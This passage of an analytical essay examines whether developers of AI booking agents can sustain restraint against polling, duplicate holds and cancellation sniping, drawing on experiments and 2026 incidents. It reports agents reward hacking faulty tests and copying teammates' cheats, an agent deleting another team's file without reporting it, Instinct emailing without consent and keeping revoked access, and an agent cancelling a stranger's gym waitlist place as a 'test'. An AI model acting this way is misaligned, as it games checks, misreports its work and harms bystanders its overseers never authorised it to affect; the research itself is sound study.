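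Developers can also read their agents' records. In 96% of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning and recommended the uncertified vendor anyway. A developer that searched its logs for such passages would find most breaches of its own policy, but its rivals and the displaced customers could not find them this way.

### When a cheat visibly works

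A booking agent that holds back will keep losing tables to agents that don't. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied something similar among teammates, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task.

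Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with an automatic label showing whether each piece had been accepted. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. All of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

A booking confirmation works like the "accepted" label, because an agent that gets the table by checking every second receives the same confirmation as one that waited its turn. Agents from rival developers don't share a record, but a single developer's agents might, such as notes on what has worked at each restaurant. All of them could then learn from one agent's successful breach. They are more likely to learn a rival's trick from a web page or a user, and Vaid tested a weak exposure of that kind. When lone agents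 saw a working cheat with no hint of who wrote it, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 when they didn't see one.

Agents also cheated 14% of the time after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test and no one cheat, compared with 0% when the record was empty. A restrained agent in a market full of snipers would see little except failures like these.

Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had been accepted. This suggests that developers would do better to delete a breach from any shared notes than to label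 it as forbidden, since a label leaves the method visible.

Handing the next problem to a new agent also reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. A developer could get much of this benefit by giving each booking its own session.

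Agents in these experiments were under more pressure than booking agents in one respect, because honest code could never pass, whereas a restrained booking agent sometimes gets the table. But no user was waiting for the result and hoping the agent would bend the rules, which made the pressure weaker than in booking.

### Which model the developer chose

Unlike the other models in Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. So some models, at least on this task, can follow a rule even when they see others benefit from breaking it.

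That may not be a fixed trait of one company's models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models to cheat and found that these could lead stronger, closed models to cheat too. According to Vaid, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in that study far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The security startup Gray Swan tests a wider range of behaviour. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in 25 scenarios, with no rival present, and counts how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, although it never cheated beside a cheating teammate in Vaid's test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). One scenario resembles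 the situation of a displaced customer, because the agent met its user's request in a way that harmed people who had no say in it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the agent, which had to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

Cheating rates differed as much between models from one company as they did between companies. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Many developers of booking agents rent their models from a company like Google. A developer that switched models to save money could end up with a much less restrained agent, even if its policy stayed the same.

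### Speed, promises and shared resources

Some simulations come closer to a market. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft researchers, AI agents ordered meals for simulated customers from agents representing restaurants. The customer agents could ask several restaurants for offers and compare them, but mostly didn't. They took the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely took the third. The researchers estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose among building contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

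Here it was the sellers who raced, and nobody lost a meal, because a restaurant could accept any number of orders. The models also date from 2025. Still, the experiment shows that agents can reward speed when nothing is scarce and no rule tells them to. If a restaurant asks an AI agent with the same habit to weigh regular guests against newcomers when it answers booking requests, the agent may still give the table to whoever wrote first. The habit also helps restraint in one way, because an agent that accepts the first suitable table has little reason to hold three.

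A developer might allow its agents to hold two tables as long as they cancel one promptly, but an agent would then have to keep track of its commitments for days. *OutfitterBench* (2026) tests this skill from the seller's side, with agents running a simulated outfitter that sells to walk-in customers and also owes goods to people who have booked ahead. In one run, an agent based on a Claude Opus model lacked the projected supply for 6% of its outstanding bookings on an average day, compared with 41% for one based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For bookings only a day or two from pickup, the shares were 9% and 52%. A flat limit of one booking per meal may be safer because an agent has less to keep track of.

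*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) began a line of work on whether agents can sustain restraint as a group. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of one model draw on a shared resource, much as villagers share a fishery. Each gains by taking more, but if they take too much together, less is left the next month. Only the most powerful models kept the resource going, and the best of them did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was important to success.

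That figure describes models more than two years old, and later work has studied institutions that might help. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes one of the simplest, a prompt line telling each agent what will happen to the resource if everyone takes more than a sustainable amount. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies agents that govern themselves in the same simulation, and cites other experiments with elected leaders, sanctions and reputation.

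Booking is in some ways a harder case than GovSim. Agents from different developers seldom talk to one another. A warning about what happens if everyone does the same also has less force, because overfishing ruins next month's catch, while greedy booking this Saturday doesn't use up next Saturday's tables. Aggressive agents can instead exhaust the patience of platforms and venues, but a model would have to be told about that or learn it in some other way.

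The experiment closest to the allocation of scarce places is more encouraging. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents submitted ranked lists of preferences on behalf of others. Under one set of rules, the Boston mechanism, each place goes first to applicants who ranked it at the top, so an applicant with an honest list can lose a place that a tactical list would have won. The agents misreported extensively under these rules, but when the rules made an honest list the best choice, they reported more truthfully than people usually do. They seem to have responded mainly to what the rules rewarded. If booking agents respond the same way, a venue that stops rewarding speed could get restraint from every developer's agents, even if the developer has no restraint policy.

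### Giving a machine only a goal

A user who types "get me a table at Don Angie on Saturday" states a goal but no method. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examined how giving instructions this way affects people's honesty. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could profit by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a machine. Of those who used the machine, one group wrote explicit rules for it, such as what to report after rolling a two, another chose example data to train it on, and a third set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

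About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75% among those who wrote rules, 50% among those who chose training data, and 15% among those who set a goal. A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures. The researchers explain that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it.

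A booking agent's text box tempts users less than the dial does, because it doesn't prompt them to put profit above accuracy. When 390 other participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among the people who wrote rules. They also asked for no more cheating from machines than from human assistants. Buttons and sliders are a greater danger to a restraint policy. A setting labelled "try harder for popular restaurants" would let users switch on aggressive polling without thinking about the people it displaces. Users would have to say what they want if the setting instead offered a choice between checking every 15 minutes and every second.

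Human assistants often refused to cheat even though they lost money by refusing, and carried out only 25% to 40% of the instructions that asked for full cheating. The four AI models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die task, and about 60% in a second task that involved evading a tax paid to the Red Cross. A hotel concierge asked to hold three tables for one couple may decline because it seems shabby, but an AI agent probably won't decline unless a restraint policy takes the place of that scruple.

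Köbis and colleagues then tested six ways of adding such a scruple. They used a general reminder about fairness, a task-specific reminder, or an outright ban, and placed each either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message. The outright ban at the end of the user's message worked best. The researchers find this discouraging because every kind of task needs its own ban. That is a small burden for a booking agent, since it performs only one kind of task and only three tactics need to be forbidden. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have all been superseded, so the ranking of the six methods may not hold for current models.

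### Choosing an agent that holds back

People can approve of restraint in a product without wanting to buy it, and the classic evidence concerns self-driving cars. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys of Americans, with between 182 and 451 participants each, about cars that might have to sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People wanted others to drive the self-sacrificing car but preferred a car that protected its passengers for themselves. In a later survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that minimised deaths.

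Booking has the same structure, but no lives are at stake. That could make people either more generous or less inclined to think about ethics. The surveys also measured stated intentions about a product that participants couldn't yet buy. They first asked participants to picture the one situation in which the product would harm them, whereas a person choosing a booking agent will usually picture an ordinary dinner.

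Regulation did not solve the problem for self-driving cars, because it made participants less willing to buy one. They gave a median of 59 for their likelihood of buying an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and his co-authors worried that such a rule could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology, though they also warned that attitudes might change because the issue was so new. This worry is weaker for booking agents. If a legal limit on polling put some people off using them, they would lose some convenience, and diners who book by hand would face less competition.

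More direct evidence comes from a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, in which people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Hu and colleagues found that automated systems that divide work among several agents could also come to favour the ones that cheat. If people one day let a general assistant pick the booking agent for each request, it might learn to send requests for hard-to-book tables to the most aggressive agent.

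Participants in Köbis's die study could see the track record, and the gain from dishonesty was obvious. Users of booking agents seldom have such a record, and those who rarely ask for contested tables would hardly notice the bookings they lose through restraint. Most of them would probably keep a restrained agent. A published comparison of how often each agent gets the tables that are hardest to book would be most likely to change their minds, as it would put readers in much the same position as the study's participants.

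## Reports from booking agents in use

The evidence from agents in use is much patchier than the evidence from experiments because, unlike an experimenter, a restaurant that receives a booking from an agent usually doesn't know which model is acting or what rule it has to follow. The evidence consists mostly of help pages, product announcements, news stories and complaints from 2026. But it involves actual users and platforms and, in one well-documented case, a person who lost a place.

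### What the developers' rules cover

The products differ most in how much they leave to the user. When Google added restaurant booking to AI Mode, its conversational search, the agent looked for restaurants with a suitable free table and then sent the user to the booking page to finish, according to Rollison in *Local Memo*. With the Claude connection, users similarly find a restaurant in the chat, then go to Resy's website or app to book a table or set an alert, according to Resy. Resy says ChatGPT users can finish booking in the chat, but still have to enter their details and confirm the reservation.

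A person needs several seconds to read an offer and tap a button, and often isn't looking at the phone. These designs therefore make cancellation sniping difficult and duplicate holds tedious, whatever the written rules are. They would not stop an agent from checking constantly and alerting its user. They also apply only to particular products, and the same company may sell another that acts more freely. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants, the internet is starting to look like* (2026) groups OpenAI's personal agent, Dots, with Meta's Muse and a newer rival, Instinct, as assistants that take over chores such as booking dinner.

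Muse has more freedom. It uses a direct connection where a business offers one and otherwise opens the business's website, according to *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026). It can also make up to 20 phone calls a day, a limit given on Meta's help page, according to *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* (Kowalski, 2026). This is the clearest numerical limit reported for any of these agents, but it is loose. If it applies to each user, Muse could call one restaurant every half hour from noon until ten at night on one person's behalf, or call 20 restaurants and book a table at each.

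Users also decide how often Muse must ask them before acting. Bland, which supplies phone lines for AI agents, notes that a permission can last for one task, cover a whole site or extend to future actions. Giving the broadest permission removes the pause for confirmation. Bland's phone plan allows one call at a time, up to an hour each, and 100 texts a day. Two companies can therefore set the rules for a single agent's calls, perhaps without either knowing how many tables the agent has already booked.

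*Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Instinct has its own phone and computer, calls businesses directly and can coordinate plans with other users' agents. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), reports that Instinct sent emails without users' consent during private testing and kept accessing inboxes after users had revoked its access. Such an agent may also exceed a cap on checks per hour.

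Owners of self-hosted agents such as OpenClaw choose the rules themselves. *Restaurant Reservations*, a guide to a booking tool for such agents, lists a "snipe" command alongside those for booking and cancelling. By default the tool asks for confirmation before running any of these commands, and it accepts booking requests only from the owner, so a friend in a group chat can't make it reserve a table. These sensible precautions protect the owner from mistakes, but they don't protect other diners, because the person who confirms the snipe is the one who wants the table.

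Reports on these products mention no explicit ban on aggressive polling, duplicate holds or cancellation sniping. This is far from proof that no developer has one. Terms of use are long, and a general duty to respect other companies' websites could cover all three tactics without naming them. But neither a restaurant nor the agent's user could tell from such a clause whether the agent may check a page every ten seconds.

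The law gives developers clearer duties on disclosure. Since 2 August, EU law has required that people dealing directly with an AI system be told so at the start, unless it is obvious. Constantin points out that the duty also binds companies based outside the EU and applies whether or not the person called is the customer. A restaurant that knows it is talking to an agent can at least decide how to respond. But Constantin also cites a Reuters report that Meta had tested using human contractors to place Muse's calls. Those callers can truthfully say they are human, while the restaurant may still be dealing with an agent that has booked elsewhere for the same evening.

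### A banned Resy account

In August, Resy banned an entrepreneur whose agent had looked for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, in New York's West Village, "hundreds of times every hour of the day", according to Jackson, who relays a CNN report. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) describes what may be the same case. In that version, an agent called Instinct sent Resy a stream of reservation attempts, and the platform suspended the user's account only temporarily. A short suspension is a much weaker deterrent than a ban. Faisal reports that sources at Resy spoke of banning multiple accounts that used bots to book at 4 Charles Prime Rib.

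If "hundreds" means 300, the agent checked once every 12 seconds. The scalping bots that The New Yorker described were at least 120 times as fast, while the alert app TableWatch is 75 times slower, checking once every 15 minutes. A developer evidently can't count on being left alone just because its agent is slower than a scalper's.

Cost also limits polling for now. Jackson says a user would probably need a premium AI subscription to search this persistently. That limit will weaken as models get cheaper. A developer can also avoid most of the cost by using a simple script to check for tables and calling the model only when one becomes available.

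In both accounts, the platform punished the user, with no mention of the developer losing its access to Resy. This affects whether aggression is profitable. In the earlier example, a month's ban on the developer would lose it 980 ordinary bookings, worth $490. If each user makes two bookings a month, the developer has 500 users, and a month's ban on one of them would lose it about 98 cents. Aggression earns the developer $1.60 a month when its rivals are all racing, so it would still profit. Two such bans a month would make aggression unprofitable, provided the platform could find the accounts.

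The user loses much more than 98 cents, since a ban shuts them out of every restaurant on the platform. Users who understand this risk have a selfish reason to choose an agent that checks less often. A similar risk surprised Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer who was trying out Instinct in October, according to Gazetteer SF. More than 20 new listings appeared on his eBay account so quickly that eBay took them for the work of a hacker, removed them and locked the account. This suggests that a slower agent could benefit its own user even where users aren't competing for anything scarce.

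Constantin reports that Instinct raised $1 billion in late September at a valuation of $10 billion, about four weeks after reports that it was raising money at $2.5 billion. Commentary in Direct Message News interprets the valuation as a bet that users, businesses and card networks will keep paying for the agent's mistakes, but investors may simply have expected the mistakes to become rarer. In either case, the account ban does not seem to have deterred investors or hurt the developer much.

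### What restaurants have noticed

Restaurateurs complain more about cancellations than about polling, which they rarely see. Amanda Signorelli, a co-owner of Golden Steer in New York, told Grub Street that AI bookings were the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors, such as a table for five booked for a party of two. Barmann, who relays the remark, adds that restaurants lose money as a result. Unlike Resy's figures on bots and brokers, Signorelli's remark is specifically about AI bookings, but it includes no numbers and comes from one restaurant, which can't always tell which bookings an agent made.

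Duplicate holds by agents would lead to cancellations, but so would ordinary mistakes. Direct Message News mentions a man in Los Angeles who had to pay a $200 cancellation fee for a table he had never authorised Instinct to book. The restaurant had a table that nobody planned to use, even though this wasn't a duplicate hold. A developer that banned duplicate holds but didn't address such errors would prevent only some of the unwanted bookings.

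Restaurants usually charge a fee to discourage unused bookings, and AI may be weakening that deterrent as well. According to Barmann, some diners respond to a cancellation charge with a lawyerly email, several pages long, that questions whether the fee is legal and demands a refund. A chatbot can write such an email in seconds. If half of all charged diners got their money back this way, a $50 fee would deter about as much as a $25 fee did before. A restaurant could raise the fee to compensate, but that might scare off guests who would have turned up.

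Barmann blamed software when Julius' Castle, a long-shuttered San Francisco restaurant, put reservations on sale and sold out in 90 seconds. If it seats 40 parties a night, a month comes to 1,200 bookings, which 1,200 eager people could make by hand in that time. Barmann also quotes a customer who had a table for a pizza event in checkout when, within two seconds, everything was gone. The event featured a famous New York pizza maker and had seats for only one night, so a crowd could explain that too. OpenTable could settle the matter from its own records, for instance by counting the bookings made within a second of the page loading.

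In Britain the complaints have been about phone calls from AI agents. Dave Strauss, a co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, takes reservation calls every day from 11 a.m. Faisal reports that Strauss became suspicious of one very lifelike caller and asked whether it was a bot. It replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process." Strauss told it never to call again. An agent that discloses it is an AI only when asked would not meet the EU's standard, though a call between a London restaurant and a London diner is outside the EU.

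Muse launched in the UK on 24 November, and Business Quarter dates the Guardian's report on the calls to four days later. Many readers will have assumed that Muse was the caller, but Kowalski stresses that nobody has confirmed this, and Business Quarter says that the difficulties go beyond any single product. A developer with a strict restraint policy could therefore be blamed for a competitor's calls. This is a reason to doubt that restaurants will reward restraint, because they first have to know whose agent they are dealing with.

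Agents that repeatedly check for tables by telephone take up staff time, whereas a website can answer thousands of checks an hour. At two minutes a call, 30 calls fill an hour on a restaurant's only line, and diners who ring during that hour hear an engaged tone. A few slow agents could make that many calls.

Some owners want to go back to taking bookings by phone. Jeremy King, who owns three London restaurants, told reporters that diners would find it much easier to get a prime table by ringing up, and Strauss would drop online booking altogether if possible. This may help against software that only works through websites, but it won't keep out agents that can make calls. Restaurants could question callers and refuse them, and would probably favour people they already know. Kimberley Coke, a concierge who books for celebrities by WhatsApp and phone, would do well under such a system, while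 a first-time caller might do no better than before.

Strauss's request also suggests a rule that a developer could adopt with little loss to its users. If a restaurant asks one agent to stop calling, the developer can put that restaurant on a list that all its agents obey. Users could still ring the few listed restaurants themselves, and a restaurant would not have to repeat its request to the developer's other agents.

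### A place lost at a Melbourne gym

The best-documented case of an agent harming another customer happened at a gym. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) dates it to 30 April and names the user as Andrew Bird. According to a first-person account on the website of the software company Affinda, popular classes filled up fast and the writer had grown tired of refreshing the page. The agent was OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its only task was to book classes.

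Within minutes, the agent reported that it could book classes weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The booking software did not check whether someone cancelling a place had the right to do so, and the agent had tested this by successfully cancelling the place of the first person on the list. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of the agent's reply: "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already."

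Bird then asked the agent to undo the cancellation. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent answered that it could not restore the member's place. A person who drops off a waiting list can usually rejoin only at the end. The agent had called its action a test, but it had cancelled a stranger's actual place before finding out whether it could reverse the cancellation.

News accounts differ on what the other member lost. KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026) calls it a gym booking, and the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) calls it a reservation. The agent's message refers to a place on the waiting list. The message is the better evidence, and it means that the member lost a chance of attending and might not have got in anyway, though the person at the head of a waiting list has the best chance.

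Some commenters on Schneier's post doubted the story. One pointed out that its source had a financial interest in making AI seem powerful, which is a fair objection because the details come largely from the user and the agent's messages. Another asked why Bird should have been alarmed when the agent had done roughly what he wanted. A plausible answer is that Bird had asked whether something was possible, and the agent treated the question as permission to try it. Schneier, a security expert, compares such systems to genies and had been telling similar stories in talks as hypothetical examples.

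Four parties could have prevented the outcome, and they had very different means of doing so:

| Party | What it contributed | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Asked whether he could move to the top of the list | Told the agent to report its options and wait |
| The agent software, OpenClaw | Let the model act on the booking system | Required confirmation before any cancellation |
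| The model maker, Anthropic | Supplied the model that chose to test the flaw on a real person | Trained the model to report such a flaw and leave it alone |
| The supplier of the booking software | Let one customer cancel another's place | Checked that the place belonged to the person cancelling it |

The booking software's supplier had the most reliable remedy, because a proper check would have stopped every agent, including one built by an unscrupulous developer. The AI Incident Database lists Anthropic and Peter Steinberger among the alleged developers and Bird as the person who deployed the system. It lists gym booking software among the implicated systems but doesn't name the supplier, even though the supplier's mistake made the harm possible.

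That doesn't excuse the others. Most people who find a neighbour's door unlocked don't go in to test whether they could take something. OpenClaw's makers could ship it with a confirmation step, but an owner can remove that. Anthropic is in a stronger position because a user who hosts OpenClaw at home still relies on Anthropic's model, so a change in the model's training reaches agents whose settings no company controls. Vaid's experiments showed that models differ in how they handle a flaw, though a coding test is quite different from a gym's waiting list. An owner who dislikes a more scrupulous model can switch to another company's.

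Legal responsibility is less clear. One of Schneier's commenters asked who would be liable when an agent breaks into a system in a way its user would not have authorised. Another expected the user to take the blame, because large companies would protect themselves in their terms. If that's right, most of the risk falls on the user, who has the least technical knowledge of the parties involved.

A restraint policy limited to the three tactics would not have covered this. The agent did not need to poll, make a duplicate hold or wait for a cancellation, because it cancelled the booking itself. A developer would also need a broader rule, such as that an agent must never change someone else's booking. This rule needs no cap or time limit, and nobody is likely to dispute what it forbids.

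This restraint would work even if only one developer adopted it, unlike a ban on sniping. No rival was trying to cancel the gym member's place, so the member would have kept it if this one agent had held back.

### Few agents, and the most wanted tables

Figures from large companies suggest that agents do not yet dominate booking. Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb all reported that agents had made only a small handful of transactions in recent weeks, according to TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*, published in November. People booked 320 million Uber rides themselves in the week of Halloween. Gazetteer SF, by contrast, cites a New York Times report that millions of people already use agents.

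Both can be true, since a person may use an agent every day for email but never to order a taxi, because the taxi app takes three taps. Companies can also only count the agents they recognise, and an agent that uses an ordinary browser under its user's account may look like a person. The true number could therefore be higher than the companies report, though it would take an enormous number of undetected agents to matter beside 320 million rides.

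Agent use on Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb is also a poor guide to agent use for contested restaurant tables. Another car is usually available, so an agent that keeps trying to book one gains its user almost nothing. Someone who has failed five times to get into 4 Charles Prime Rib has a much better reason to try an agent, and even a very small number of such people can change who gets in. Suppose 2,000 people want 20 tables on a Saturday. If one in a thousand uses an agent that always wins, two agents take a tenth of the tables. If one in a hundred does, 20 agents take them all, and the other 1,980 people get no table. In both cases, a national survey would find that hardly anyone books with an agent.

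Business Quarter notes that no comprehensive figures exist for British restaurants, and the American reports contain none either. The cases that reach the news are a sample biased in both directions. Reporters are more likely to cover an agent that removes a stranger from a waiting list than one that books a quiet bistro on a Tuesday, so the coverage makes agents look more aggressive than they usually are. But it also misses most displaced customers, who seldom know that an agent beat them. The gym member's loss became known only because the agent described what it had done and its user made the story public.

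A platform could produce much better evidence by publishing, for its hundred most sought-after restaurants, the share of bookings made through agents it recognises and how many of those bookings diners cancelled. The share across all restaurants would be less useful, because thousands of ordinary tables would hide any effect on the contested ones.

### Do users leave an agent that holds back?

No figures have emerged on whether users leave a restrained agent for an aggressive one. No large developer has presented its agent as the restrained one, so there is no clear case to study. AI Mode and the Claude connection come closest, since they leave the last step to the user, while Muse and Instinct can complete the booking themselves. Comparing their growth would reveal little about the effect of restraint, because people choose among these products for many other reasons, such as price, privacy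 and which app they already have on their phone.

The public complaints are about agents that did too much. Users objected to a restaurant table they had not asked for and to access they had tried to withdraw. Direct Message News reported that one user asked Instinct about a flight's cancellation terms and found that it had cancelled the flight. These complaints suggest that users want agents that keep to their instructions, but they don't show that anyone would give up a Saturday table for strangers. They may also underrepresent users who simply failed to get a table, since those users had less reason to post.

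Developers could use their own records to measure whether users leave after an agent fails to get them a table. Luck partly decides who gets a contested table, so users who got one and users who just missed one should be fairly similar. A developer could compare how many of each group are still using its agent three months later. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 90% of the users who got a table stay but only 60% of those who missed one do. In the earlier contest among ten agents, if one developer alone holds back, its success rate on contested tables falls from 10% to 1.1%. For every hundred users who each ask for one such table, about nine more fail to get it and about three more leave. The increase is small because aggressive agents mostly fail too when they all want the same table.

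This comparison would miss users who leave because a friend's agent succeeded where theirs failed, or because they read a ranking of agents. Some users would also request contested tables repeatedly, so their losses would add up. A developer would have to track these frequent users separately, and they may well be the ones who pay for the most expensive subscription.

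## The record of voluntary industry codes

A developer that fears losing its most eager users to a more aggressive agent would feel safer if its rivals signed the same restraint policy. Booking agents are too new for such a code to have a record, but other industries have tried voluntary codes for decades. The closest technical precedent is robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors may fetch. The most thoroughly studied code is Responsible Care, which American chemical companies adopted in 1989.

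### A file that nobody enforces

In 1994 the webmaster Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt after crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, had overwhelmed Koster's site. According to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, search engines and other crawler operators adopted it as an informal standard, and it worked for over 20 years. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, then formalized it in *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022). That document says crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". A site has to detect and block crawlers that ignore them. The proposal *terms.txt* (2026) describes later files of this type as "declarations with nothing behind them".

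Many crawlers obeyed anyway, probably because obedience cost little and search engines and websites needed each other. The newer AI crawlers have a mixed record. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) measured how often each bot complied with three kinds of rule:

| Bot | Delay between requests | Limits on parts of a site | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
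| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |

The makers of the first three bots had promised to respect the file, and their bots obeyed the ban every time. The other two makers had made no such promise. Apple had also promised to respect the file, but its bot complied only 4% of the time.

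The delay rule is the nearest equivalent to a cap on polling, but its figures are the hardest to interpret because a bot that rarely visits a site will leave long gaps between requests even if it has never read the file. That may be why PerplexityBot did so well on delays despite doing so badly on the ban.

Compliance seems to have worsened since. TollBit (2025), which sells websites tools to monitor and charge AI bots, found that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their robots.txt files. TollBit profits when websites worry about bots, and it counts every request to a forbidden page as a bypass,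 even if the bot's maker never promised to obey robots.txt. Its figures also make obscure bots look more compliant, because sites haven't written rules for them.

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by running two websites of their own, asking AI services about the pages, and reading the server logs. For 99.9% of its page requests, Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour. OpenAI's fetcher never requested it. The researchers could not attribute any such request to xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, whose fetcher presents itself as an ordinary browser. A service that never reads the file can hardly obey it, but the test sites allowed all bots, so the experiment does not show whether the services that read it would obey a ban.

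The same researchers tested a signal that would matter more to a busy booking platform. An overloaded server can send a Retry-After header, which specifies how many seconds a visitor should wait before trying again. They set the wait to ten seconds, and none of the three services waited and then retried. Anthropic's fetcher did not retry, OpenAI's retried too soon after one type of error and did not retry after the other, and xAI's sent its usual burst of overlapping requests.

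### Whether an agent is a crawler

OpenAI once listed ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when a user asks a question, among the bots that robots.txt governs. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* describes how OpenAI removed that commitment in December 2025. OpenAI now says that because a user initiates these visits, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Google makes the same distinction. Its common crawlers always obey robots.txt on automatic crawls, but its user-triggered fetchers, including one for agents that act on websites, generally ignore it. Anthropic applies robots.txt to both its crawlers and Claude-User, its equivalent of ChatGPT-User.

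The case for an exemption is reasonable. A person's browser doesn't check robots.txt, and an agent that opens one page for one person adds no more traffic than the person would have. But Chen and colleagues point out that an agent passes the page to software instead of showing it to the user, which arguably makes it more like a crawler.

The case for an exemption is even weaker for booking. Google describes fetchers as typically making a single request on behalf of a user. But if a user types "tell me when a table opens" and an agent checks every 15 minutes for three weeks, that single request leads to 2,016 visits to the page. The first visit resembles a browser's, but the repeated checks are more like the traffic that led Koster to propose robots.txt. A booking code could avoid the dispute over exemptions by limiting the number of checks, regardless of who or what started them.

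Anthropic's position is also a case of unilateral restraint, because two of its largest rivals do the opposite. PPC Land reports that 26% of North American websites and 9% of European ones disallow Claude-User, so Claude must skip pages that ChatGPT may open. Anthropic confirmed the policy in February 2026, and its fetcher was still reading robots.txt in Chen and colleagues' tests that autumn, so the policy has outlasted OpenAI's by most of a year.

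That is encouraging, but web pages differ from contested bookings. An article is still available after a rival reads it, and a user who can't get one article can usually make do with another. Anthropic's commitment also covers its crawlers and fetchers, while a separate document covers the browsers it hosts for Claude to complete tasks in, which an agent would need to book a table on a site with no direct connection.

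### Responsible Care without penalties

Chemical companies had a stronger reason than crawler operators to police one another. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Its main trade association responded with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Nash, who compared such codes across American trade associations, found them in industries that people regard as unsafe or untrustworthy. Developers of booking agents could end up with a similar reputation, since a restaurant that can't tell whose agent is calling will blame them all.

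Responsible Care's codes listed over 100 management practices but set no limit on emissions. Members had to reduce waste continuously but chose their own targets and methods, so in principle a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

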